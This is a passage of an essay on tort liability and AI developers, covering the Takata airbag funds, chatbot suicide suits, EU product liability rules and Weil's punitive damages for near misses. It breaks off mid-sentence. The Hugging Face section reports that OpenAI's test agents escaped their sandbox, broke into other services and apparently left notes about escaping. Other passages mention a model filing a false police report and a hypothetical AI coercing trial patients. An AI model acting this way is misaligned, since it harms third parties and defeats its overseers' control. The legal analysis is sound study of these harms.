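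People injured by the airbags could claim from two funds, the $125 million from the criminal case and a trust from the bankruptcy. *If You Were Injured by a Malfunctioning Takata Airbag* (Green 2022), by Eric Green, the law professor who runs both funds, put the trust at about $140 million. Lieff Cabraser, one of the victims' law firms, had described a planned payment scale for the trust that ran from $10,000 for bruising to $5 million for death or loss of eyesight.

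Actual payments started much lower. The criminal fund's first round paid 102 people $9.8 million, an average of about $96,000 each. Awards ranged from $643.40 to $608,013, according to FenderBender's *Takata Victims to Receive $9.8M in First Round of Payouts* (2019). Two years later, 161 earlier recipients got another $46 million, an average of about $286,000 each. Green said in the Takata Special Master's *Takata Airbag Funds announce $46,000,000 in Supplemental Victim Payments* (2021) that the funds still couldn't compensate them fully and that he expected hundreds more claims.

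The two funds add up to about $265 million. At the government's value of $9.1 million per death, the 28 American deaths alone come to $255 million, which would leave about $10 million for more than 400 injured people. Collecting more money was slow. Montgomery (2021) reports in *Takata Ch. 11 Trustee Must Take $53M Insurer Claim To Japan* that in December 2021 a Delaware bankruptcy judge told the trustee to take a $53 million dispute with an insurance company to a court in Japan. In 2025 a Miami jury awarded $3 million to a driver whose airbag had shot a piece of metal several inches long into his arm, but the defendant was the trust, and a larger award doesn't add money to the fund it is paid from.

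People hurt in Hondas did better, because Honda was solvent. A carmaker is liable for a defective part in a car it sells, whoever made the part. In the bankruptcy, Honda agreed to pay its own customers all of their compensatory damages, with no deduction for Takata's share of the blame, and to give up defenses such as time limits. *Takata bankruptcy resolutions reached, more news to come for victims* (Dean, 2018), written by a lawyer for the victims, describes these terms. At least 20 of the 28 Americans killed were in Hondas, so most of the bereaved families could claim against a company that was able to pay.

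### Did the carmakers keep watch?

This arrangement could also fix the incentive to prevent harm. If a supplier can't pay for the harm it does, the law can hold a richer company liable too, which gives that company a reason to check the supplier's work. Shavell lists this among his remedies, provided the richer company can control what the supplier does.

Carmakers were exposed to the full cost of a bad inflator, yet for fifteen years they accepted test data that Takata had made up. The Justice Department treats them as victims of the deception. But Fasig Brooks, a law firm, writes that Honda paid $96.5 million in August 2020 to settle an investigation into its part in the affair, and that it faced allegations of approving the airbags although it knew they might rupture. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but the threat of liability failed on both accounts. Either the carmakers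 didn't check well enough to catch the fraud, or at least one of them knew about the danger and kept buying.

Carmakers now watch Takata inflators more closely. On November 20, 2026, Honda and Toyota announced recalls of about 1.6 million vehicles with a different kind of Takata inflator, one that contains a drying agent. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that none of these had ruptured. The carmakers acted before anyone got hurt, on early evidence of a risk from long-term monitoring and computer models of how the propellant ages. Years of regulatory attention and bad publicity also pushed them to act, so liability was not the only cause. Still, although it came about two decades late, this is the behavior that the theory predicts from a company that will have to pay.

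### Arranging to be unable to pay

Takata didn't plan its bankruptcy, but a company that foresees a large liability might plan for one by moving the dangerous part of its business into a subsidiary with few assets. Under limited liability, shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and this protection extends to parent companies.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) looked for signs that American companies were trying to escape liability between 1967 and 1980, when lawsuits over workplace diseases were growing. A small firm can close down before its workers fall ill, so if companies were doing this, small firms should have multiplied fastest in the industries that exposed workers most to hazardous substances. Ringleb and Wiggins found this pattern, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small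 corporations by about 20 percent.

The effect is big, but the comparison is loose. Dangerous industries differ from safe ones in many ways, and the 1970s also brought new safety and environmental regulation, which small firms may have escaped more easily. Some of the small companies could have been formed for that reason.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) ran a cleaner test in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company doesn't have to pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns and generally controls the subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts had previously held parents liable more readily than others, so the ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in both areas before and after the ruling.

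Emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parent companies had gained protection from liability. The plants weren't producing more, but they seem to have invested less in equipment that reduces pollution. Shavell's theory predicts this drop in care.

Parent companies responded to a change in liability, which is better evidence of deterrence than most studies of product liability have produced. But they responded modestly, perhaps because pollution permits and regulators' inspections still applied to every plant. A company with no regulator might neglect safety more.

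### Bankruptcy for those who can pay

Bankruptcy is meant to divide up what an insolvent company has left. It also pauses lawsuits, gathers them before one judge and can bind people who object to the result, so it attracts solvent companies and owners too. American courts have recently been resisting this use of bankruptcy, as three cases show.

GM was truly bankrupt in 2009. It sold its good assets to a new company, also called General Motors, under a court order that freed the buyer from most old claims. The new GM accepted responsibility for later accidents in older cars, but not for crashes before the sale or for the lost value of defective cars. When the ignition switch scandal broke, the new GM used the order to resist suits over both. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that it couldn't, because the old GM had known, or should have known, about the switch and hadn't told the owners,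 so they had no chance to object to the sale. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017, so the ruling stood.

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing thousands of lawsuits. Its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company over roughly the previous decade. They offered to return some of it if the court barred all further opioid suits against them, although they weren't bankrupt themselves. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a bankruptcy court can't grant such protection without the claimants' consent. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan under which the family pays more, up to $7 billion over fifteen years, and people who reject the plan can still sue them.

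Johnson & Johnson was financially healthy when tens of thousands of people blamed its talcum powder for their cancer. In 2021 it used a Texas law to split a subsidiary into two companies, left the talc claims in one of them and had that company file for bankruptcy. An appeals court dismissed the case because the new company could draw on its parent's money and wasn't in financial distress. A second attempt failed in 2023. In March 2025 a Houston judge rejected a third, which included an offer of about $9 billion, and Johnson & Johnson said it would return to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

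None of the three got the full protection they wanted, so these maneuvers protect companies less than critics sometimes fear. But they still delay payment. Johnson & Johnson's attempts took about three and a half years, and at a 7 percent discount rate, a payment delayed that long costs a company about a fifth less. For a defendant facing $9 billion in claims, that is a saving of nearly $2 billion.

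### What an AI developer could pay

The biggest AI developers could easily pay for ordinary harm. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $127 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, and about $47 billion in long-term debt. Its cash and securities were 26 times what Merck paid to settle the Vioxx cases.

Companies that make only AI are harder to judge, because most of their wealth is an estimate of future profits. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and OpenAI announced a round in March that valued it at $852 billion. These valuations go out of date within months, and they aren't money that victims can collect. If customers, regulators and prosecutors all blamed a developer's model for a catastrophe, the developer might have few future profits to offer investors in exchange for cash.

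Victims would also have to share the company's assets with its other creditors. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as chips or buildings, get paid from those assets first. Victims then split what is left with the remaining creditors, who for an AI company might include the owners of data centers it had promised to rent for years. Suppose a failed developer's assets sell for $60 billion, and it owes $40 billion to secured lenders, $60 billion to other businesses and $140 billion to victims. After the secured lenders are paid, $20 billion is left to cover $200 billion of claims, so victims receive $14 billion, a tenth of what they are owed.

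Even Alphabet could not pay for a disaster on the scale that worries Weil. The pathogen in the earlier example killed a hundred thousand people. At $9.1 million per death, the loss would be $910 billion, about seven times Alphabet's cash. If a million people died, the loss would be $9.1 trillion, and no developer could pay more than a small part of that. Insurance could cover some of the loss, but insurers can pay only so much too.

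The valuation does matter for deterrence, though, because shareholders lose it if the company collapses, whether or not any of it reaches the victims. Suppose a developer is worth $400 billion and a precaution would cut the chance of the $9.1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution is worth $45.5 billion to society and $2 billion to the shareholders (0.5 percent of $400 billion), so the company will pay for it if it costs less than $2 billion. That much money buys a lot of testing and security. The shareholders' potential loss is probably the best reason to expect some caution from a rich developer, even about disasters whose damages it could never pay.

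But much of this caution may have nothing to do with tort law. If a disaster on that scale would ruin the company anyway, through lost customers, criminal charges and a ban on its models, shareholders already stand to lose nearly all of the $2 billion. Liability adds only the loss of whatever part of the company would otherwise have survived. It also can't motivate precautions that cost between $2 billion and $45.5 billion, which might include holding back a profitable model for a year.

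Small developers have much less to lose. The harm Takata could cause grew with its sales, so a supplier that made only a thousand inflators could injure only a limited number of people. But a company with $20 million can train or adapt a software model that millions of people use, and its expected liability for a catastrophic risk would be close to nothing.

The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The releaser may be a startup, a university or one person who has removed the safety training from someone else's model. It often earns nothing per download, so it builds up no money to pay claims as the model spreads, and it can't recall the copies. If a business puts the model into a product, victims may be able to sue a company that can pay, as Takata's victims could sue Honda, and that gives the business a reason to test what it downloads. If a criminal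 runs the model on his own computer, there is no such company to sue.

Heavier liability might push risky work toward companies that can't pay, if the pattern that Ringleb and Wiggins found carries over. A large lab that faced strict liability for a dangerous model could license it to a thinly funded company or leave that market to smaller rivals. The law could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they release a powerful model. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A startup whose model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 billion in harm could easily afford the expected loss of $100,000, but almost no startup could show that it had $100 billion.

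## What can be proved against a frontier AI developer?

Even a developer with $100 billion pays no damages unless a plaintiff can prove a case against it. American law has no general rules for harm done by AI, so victims have to rely on the tort law that courts developed in cases about cars, drugs and hunting accidents. A plaintiff has to show that the model is a defective product or that the developer was careless, that the defect or carelessness caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

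### Product, defect, cause and loss

Product liability developed around physical goods, and AI developers argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech. If a court calls it a service, the plaintiff can still sue for negligence. Losing the product claim matters less in many states than in California, because courts there already judge designs and warnings by a test close to negligence. In California, a plaintiff can also win a product claim by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proposing a better design. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, rely on that test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

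Many other states require the plaintiff to describe a reasonable alternative design, and how hard that is depends on the harm. A family can easily describe a chatbot that stops discussing suicide and gives the number of a helpline. But if a model helped the group in the earlier example make its pathogen, the plaintiff would have to describe a version that would have refused to help the group and still been useful to ordinary biologists. A jury could find the original design reasonable if a filter that stopped the group would also have blocked one in ten legitimate questions.

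A negligence claim has a different weakness. If the best available safeguards would cut the number of break-ins by a company's AI agents from ten a year to two, a developer that uses them owes nothing in negligence for the remaining two. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for harm that reasonable care can't eliminate.

Causation is more complicated when a user or a criminal directly causes the harm. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a company liable for a crime that someone else committed with its product. They make an exception when a careful company would have guarded against the crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable to a tenant who is robbed. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and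 had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the scholars Weil was arguing against, co-wrote a 2024 primer on large-scale AI damages for the research institute RAND. It concludes that developers face a significant risk of liability when other people misuse their models, but that states may treat such cases very differently.

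The plaintiff also has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the model. If the pathogen group could have found the same instructions in a textbook, the developer has a good defense. A 2025 California law bars AI companies from arguing that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously (Aesop Academy, 2026), but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

Finally, courts rarely compensate purely financial loss, because one accident can disrupt thousands of businesses far from it. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California refused to let businesses recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove their customers out of the area. If an AI agent took a payment network offline for a day and shops lost $50 million in sales, they would recover nothing under the same reasoning, and the developer's expected liability would leave out most of the harm.

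### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia brought the first major case. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the app's characters. In October 2024 she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. The founders had earlier developed a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies.

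The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) explains. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that Character.AI is a product where the claims concern defects in the app, but not where they concern the ideas or expressions in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

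The line between design and expression will be hard to draw, because a chatbot's design causes harm through the words the chatbot produces. Failing to check users' ages is clearly a matter of design, but a character's declaration of love to a 14-year-old is both a result of the design and a form of expression.

Conway also rejected, for the time being, the defense that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. She allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the maker of a component, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025). The Google ruling resembles the rule that made Honda responsible for Takata's inflators, except that here the richer company had supplied the part.

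ABC17 News reported that the defendants settled in January 2026 with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available, and no jury considered whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and become his "suicide coach." In February 2026 a California court grouped their case with eleven others, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33, and the parties still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A father in Lebanon brought one of the newer cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In April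 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT.

Another open question is whether Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers chatbots. The plaintiffs say it doesn't, because the company's own product generates the text.

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and is trying to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Eight more states filed similar suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful.

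A state that proves a company misled consumers generally doesn't have to show that a particular conversation caused a particular death, so it avoids the hardest part of a family's case. It can also seek penalties that don't depend on any victim's losses. But such a suit punishes a company for what it said about its product, so a developer could respond either by making the product safer or by promising less.

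### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their products during the litigation:

| When | What changed | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Character.AI stopped rating its app as suitable for 12-year-olds | Setzer had died six months earlier, and nobody had yet sued over his death |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced new protections for minors and a pop-up with a suicide helpline | Garcia sued |
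| December 2024 | Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers | Families in Texas sued |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | Raine's parents had sued in August, and the Senate held a hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats | Several suits were under way, and regulators were asking questions |

The changes in late 2024 and September 2025 came so soon after lawsuits that this was probably not a coincidence. A parental control system takes more than a month to build, so the companies had probably already been working on some of the changes, and the suits may mainly have affected their timing. That would fit Graham's finding that liability for car defects sped up improvements that would eventually have come anyway.

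The suits are a weaker explanation for the 2025 ban, the most drastic change, which came a year after Garcia sued and six months after Conway's ruling. Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. But much of that attention began with the lawsuits, so they may have worked through the press and regulators, as Goldberg and Zipursky say suits often do.

Apart from the ban, these are mostly cheap additions to an existing product, which is what the theory predicts when liability is weak or uncertain. They also address a harm with an identifiable victim, a written record and a grieving family who can describe it to a jury. We can infer little from them about whether liability would make a developer delay a profitable model because of a remote chance of disaster.

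### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13. The agents reached internal credentials, a database and five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to users. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

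If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, product liability would hardly help, because the damage came from an internal test and not from a product OpenAI had sold. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased. The same problem would arise with any model that causes harm before its release, however dangerous it is.

Hugging Face would therefore have to prove negligence, and the public evidence of it is fairly strong. OpenAI had reduced the models' safety refusals for the test. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that security researchers blamed OpenAI's apparent failure to isolate the test environment properly. OpenAI also reportedly didn't know what had happened until Hugging Face announced it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that checking agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring."

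The attack also seems to have been foreseeable. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's models had behaved oddly throughout testing. One agent had reportedly left notes for later versions about escaping closed environments. This account comes from anonymous sources, so a plaintiff would need OpenAI's own records to prove it and to show when someone at the company read the notes.

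Causation is simpler than in the chatbot cases, since no user or criminal came between OpenAI and the victim. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, though OpenAI might argue that it never intended what its agents did. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law is unclear on whether the agents are an extension of the company, but the California statute would stop OpenAI from blaming their autonomy.

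The loss is the weakest part of the claim. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*. Nobody was hurt and nothing physically broke. A court might treat the compromised machines as damaged property, or it might see only a financial loss and dismiss the claim. The federal law against hacking lets victims sue for the cost of responding to a break-in, but it requires intentional access, and OpenAI says its agents did something it "did not intend."

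Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible, but it hadn't sued when Delangue made two public demands later that month. He wanted OpenAI to release the agents' records and to give $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defenses, a figure that wasn't an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. He also said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Companies in the same industry may have good reasons to avoid a court fight, so a developer can end up paying nothing even when the claim against it is solid.

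OpenAI still bore some costs. Forlini's sources said it used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate, although some of that may have come out of its existing research budget. The investigation found that the agents had breached four other services. In August an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know whether they could trust it, so it had a reason to act even if Hugging Face never sued.

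Other plaintiffs did raise the incident in court. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cited it in their October complaints, and Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### Suing before the disaster

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop developing more advanced AI models. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, seeks no damages. The nonprofits argue that the companies are engaging in an unfair business practice and creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. As evidence, they describe the Hugging Face incident and several others, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia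 police.

An order of this kind is appealing where the possible harm is catastrophic, because it doesn't depend on whether the developer can pay and it would come before anyone dies. It would also avoid the need to prove afterward which model had helped the criminals.

But tort law mostly deals with harm that has already happened, and a plaintiff who only faces a risk usually can't claim damages. To get an order against future harm, a plaintiff normally has to show that the harm is likely and imminent. That is hard to show for a possible disaster at an unknown date, caused by a model that doesn't exist yet. The past incidents are easier to prove, but they were far less serious, and a judge could respond to them by ordering better security instead of a halt.

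The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. California allows a private plaintiff to sue over unfair business practices only if it has lost money or property as a result. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to respond to the practice. The nonprofits may be able to do the same, but they will have to prove a concrete loss of their own, even though their case is about the survival of humanity.

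If the plaintiffs win, the judge will have to decide what counts as further development, how to tell whether five companies are complying, and when they may start again. Judges often prefer to leave such decisions to legislatures. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* found lawyers doubtful that these suits would work.

A narrower request can succeed quickly. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks, until a fuller hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She could identify the person in danger, the source of the danger and a remedy that would place almost no burden on OpenAI.

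State attorneys general are in a better position than the nonprofits because the law already authorizes them to act for the public. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida made the request, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. OpenAI was already slowing its research in August because of the Hugging Face incident, so the pause is better evidence that a serious accident can change a developer's plans than that a pending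 motion can.

### The candor problem

The nonprofits based much of their case on the companies' own statements. They quote Altman calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. They also cite a filing made two days before the suit, in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Under negligence, a company is liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and a company that knew of a danger and went ahead anyway risks punitive damages. A published warning helps prove both points. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) conclude that candor is "good for safety but terrible for litigation" and expect companies' lawyers to push for less of it. Shavell raised the same worry about safety research, as did Viscusi about GM's analyses.

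An early safety concern has already hurt a defendant in Garcia's case. In 2021, Google employees worried that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Judge Conway held that Garcia's allegations about this concern made it plausible that Google knew Character.AI was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that a court can't consider anything Google did later to fix the problem when it rules on a motion to dismiss.

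That objection points to an unfairness in timing. A plaintiff can cite a company's warnings in the initial complaint, but the company may have to wait months or years for a court to consider its precautions. Since most cases settle before trial, the warnings may affect the settlement more than the precautions do.

A record of precautions is also a defense, because it helps a company show that it took reasonable care. In May 2025, OpenAI won a case partly on this basis against Mark Walters, a radio host who sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a party to a lawsuit. The judge pointed to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and to its efforts to reduce them. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports the outcome.

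Walters had a weak case because the journalist who received the false answer didn't believe it. Precautions will be less persuasive to the family of someone who died. They also help the defense only if they address the danger. A test showing that a model often escapes its environment is useful to the defense if the company then fixed the environment, but very damaging if it didn't. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises companies to document their risk controls because jurors may treat even unexpected behavior by an AI system as foreseeable.

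General warnings are probably less dangerous to a company than specific ones. Altman's remark about humanity wouldn't help a plaintiff show that OpenAI knew a particular test environment was insecure, but an engineer's email might. Public warnings are also hard to suppress completely, since a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its major risks. The bigger danger, then, is that managers will discourage internal tests and frank reports, because outsiders would never notice they were missing.

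There is little evidence that this is happening at AI companies. After the Hugging Face incident, a former OpenAI employee told Forlini that his friends at the company had stopped talking about it. But within a month, two OpenAI staff members described the incident in detail at a public security conference. Companies have slight legal protection in such cases, because federal courts don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. The rule doesn't cover tests and warnings from before the accident, which could have prevented it.

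### Europe's new rules

The European Union has settled by statute some questions that American courts are still debating. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law.

| Question | United States | Revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI software a product? | Courts haven't settled it | Yes |
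| Does the victim have to show carelessness? | Often, in effect, for designs and warnings | No |
| Does the victim have to describe a safer design? | In many states | No |
| Can a court presume a defect or its effect? | Rarely | Yes, in certain situations |
| Can the victim recover purely financial loss? | Rarely | No |

The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can take into account that an AI system keeps learning after release. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its own software updates.

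The biggest change concerns evidence. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

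Suppose the developer of the health assistant in the earlier example won't release its logs. A European or an American patient could get a court to order disclosure. The European patient could win without finding out why the model made the mistake, but the American patient would usually need an expert to explain what was wrong with it.

The directive also addresses some of the intervening wrongdoing that complicates American cases. A company can't reduce what it owes merely because someone else, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the product, contributed to the harm. The victim must still show that the product's defect helped cause the harm.

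Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, a developer isn't liable if scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. Published research weakens this defense for every developer, because the test is what anyone could have known, not what the company knew. A developer therefore gains less by keeping quiet about a danger that others have already described. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so people harmed by a model that a hobbyist gives away may have no claim under the directive.

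Under the directive, victims can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, which would help some of the people who say that chatbots reinforced their delusions. They can also recover for damaged property and for lost data that they didn't use for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, and it doesn't treat discrimination or a breach of privacy as damage in itself. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to bring negligence claims over AI under national law, but abandoned it in 2025.

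Only individuals can claim under the directive. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Paris instead, the company would have had to sue under French fault law, and the new presumptions would not have helped it.

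## Pricing catastrophes: punitive damages for near misses

All these rules, American and European, depend on there being a working court and a defendant with money after the harm, and a catastrophe could leave neither. Weil has in mind human extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from functioning, and disasters that are too expensive to insure. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, that would cover a thousand deaths.

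He also described a bet that this leaves a developer free to take. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction and a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so the extinction risk has an expected cost of $80 billion, even without counting future generations. The expected profit is only $50 billion, so the release is a bad bet for the world. It's still an excellent bet for the shareholders, who weigh that $50 billion against a one-in-a-million chance of losing their company and their lives.

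### What Weil would change

Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals as abnormally dangerous, like keeping a tiger. Developers would then be strictly liable, even for harm from models they use only internally, which product liability doesn't cover. Victims wouldn't have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, which Weil thinks would often be impossible because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe.

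Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence instead. He notes that courts already let juries find a drug company negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, so juries could also find a developer negligent for releasing a model at all. He also makes Shavell's point that negligence deters better when the harm exceeds the developer's assets, because a jury might still clear a developer that takes extra care.

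This is a good argument against relying on strict liability alone. Weil answers it by adding punitive damages, which would make the developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a legislature adopted strict liability without the punitive damages, developers could have less reason to guard against the largest disasters than they do now.

The punitive damages would apply to near misses, meaning incidents whose losses the developer can pay for but whose cause could also have produced a catastrophe. Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited to the trial, but the incident shows that the system will deceive and coerce people to reach its goal. Its developer presumably thought the system was safe,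 and couldn't have known that its failure would be so limited.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

*N* is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the developer trained or released the model. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the model, so *CP ÷ CT* is the plaintiff's share. The last term adjusts that share for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe.

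Weil measures this relationship as an elasticity. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity (*EP*) is 1. If the same precautions reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

Suppose the system in the clinical trial was certain to do $50 million of harm by deceiving patients and another $50 million by miscalculating doses, and that the uninsurable risk was valued at $1 billion. Without the elasticity term, each group of patients would get $500 million in punitive damages. If the elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for dosing errors, the deceived patients would get $833 million and the patients harmed by dosing errors would get $167 million. The developer would then have much more reason to fix the deception, which could also lead to a catastrophe, than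 to fix the dosing errors.

Weil suggests diverting part of the punitive damages from victims to a fund for AI safety. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report from the law and AI research institute LawAI, also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic, uninsurable risks.

### The award for a $50 million accident

Suppose a model has a fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, equivalent to about a million deaths. The expected loss is $1 billion. The fault also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss that does $50 million in harm. The developer is worth $40 billion and could remove the fault for $200 million.

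If the company owed only compensatory damages, it would leave the fault alone. A 1 percent chance of paying $50 million has an expected cost of $500,000, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the whole company has an expected cost of $4 million. The company has no financial reason to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $4.5 million, even though the world would gain $1 billion if it did.

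Weil's award has to make the developer's expected payment equal the full $1 billion, but a court can collect only if the near miss happens. Because the near miss has a 1 percent chance of happening, the award has to be $1 billion divided by 1 percent, or $100 billion, which is 2,000 times the compensatory damages. If the chance were 10 percent, $10 billion would be enough, or 200 times the compensatory damages.

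The size of the award therefore depends on how much more common the near miss is than the catastrophe. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, near misses must be a thousand times as common to bring the award down to $10 billion, about what Weil says an insurer might cover.

The $100 billion figure follows from Weil's formula only if *CT* is the harm someone could have expected beforehand, which here is 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000. Weil defines it that way, but he also says that estimating it mostly means adding up the harm the system has actually done. That would make *CT* $50 million and the award only $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay 1 percent of that, or $10 million, and would again choose not to fix the fault. So a court would need to estimate the chance of the near miss as well as the chance of the catastrophe.

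### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that it escapes control. Hanson is less worried about this than many others are, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and impose little burden if it is low. He reasoned that for every extreme scenario there are probably many similar but less extreme ones, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails.

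Hanson also wants strict liability, but he would calculate the total damages as:

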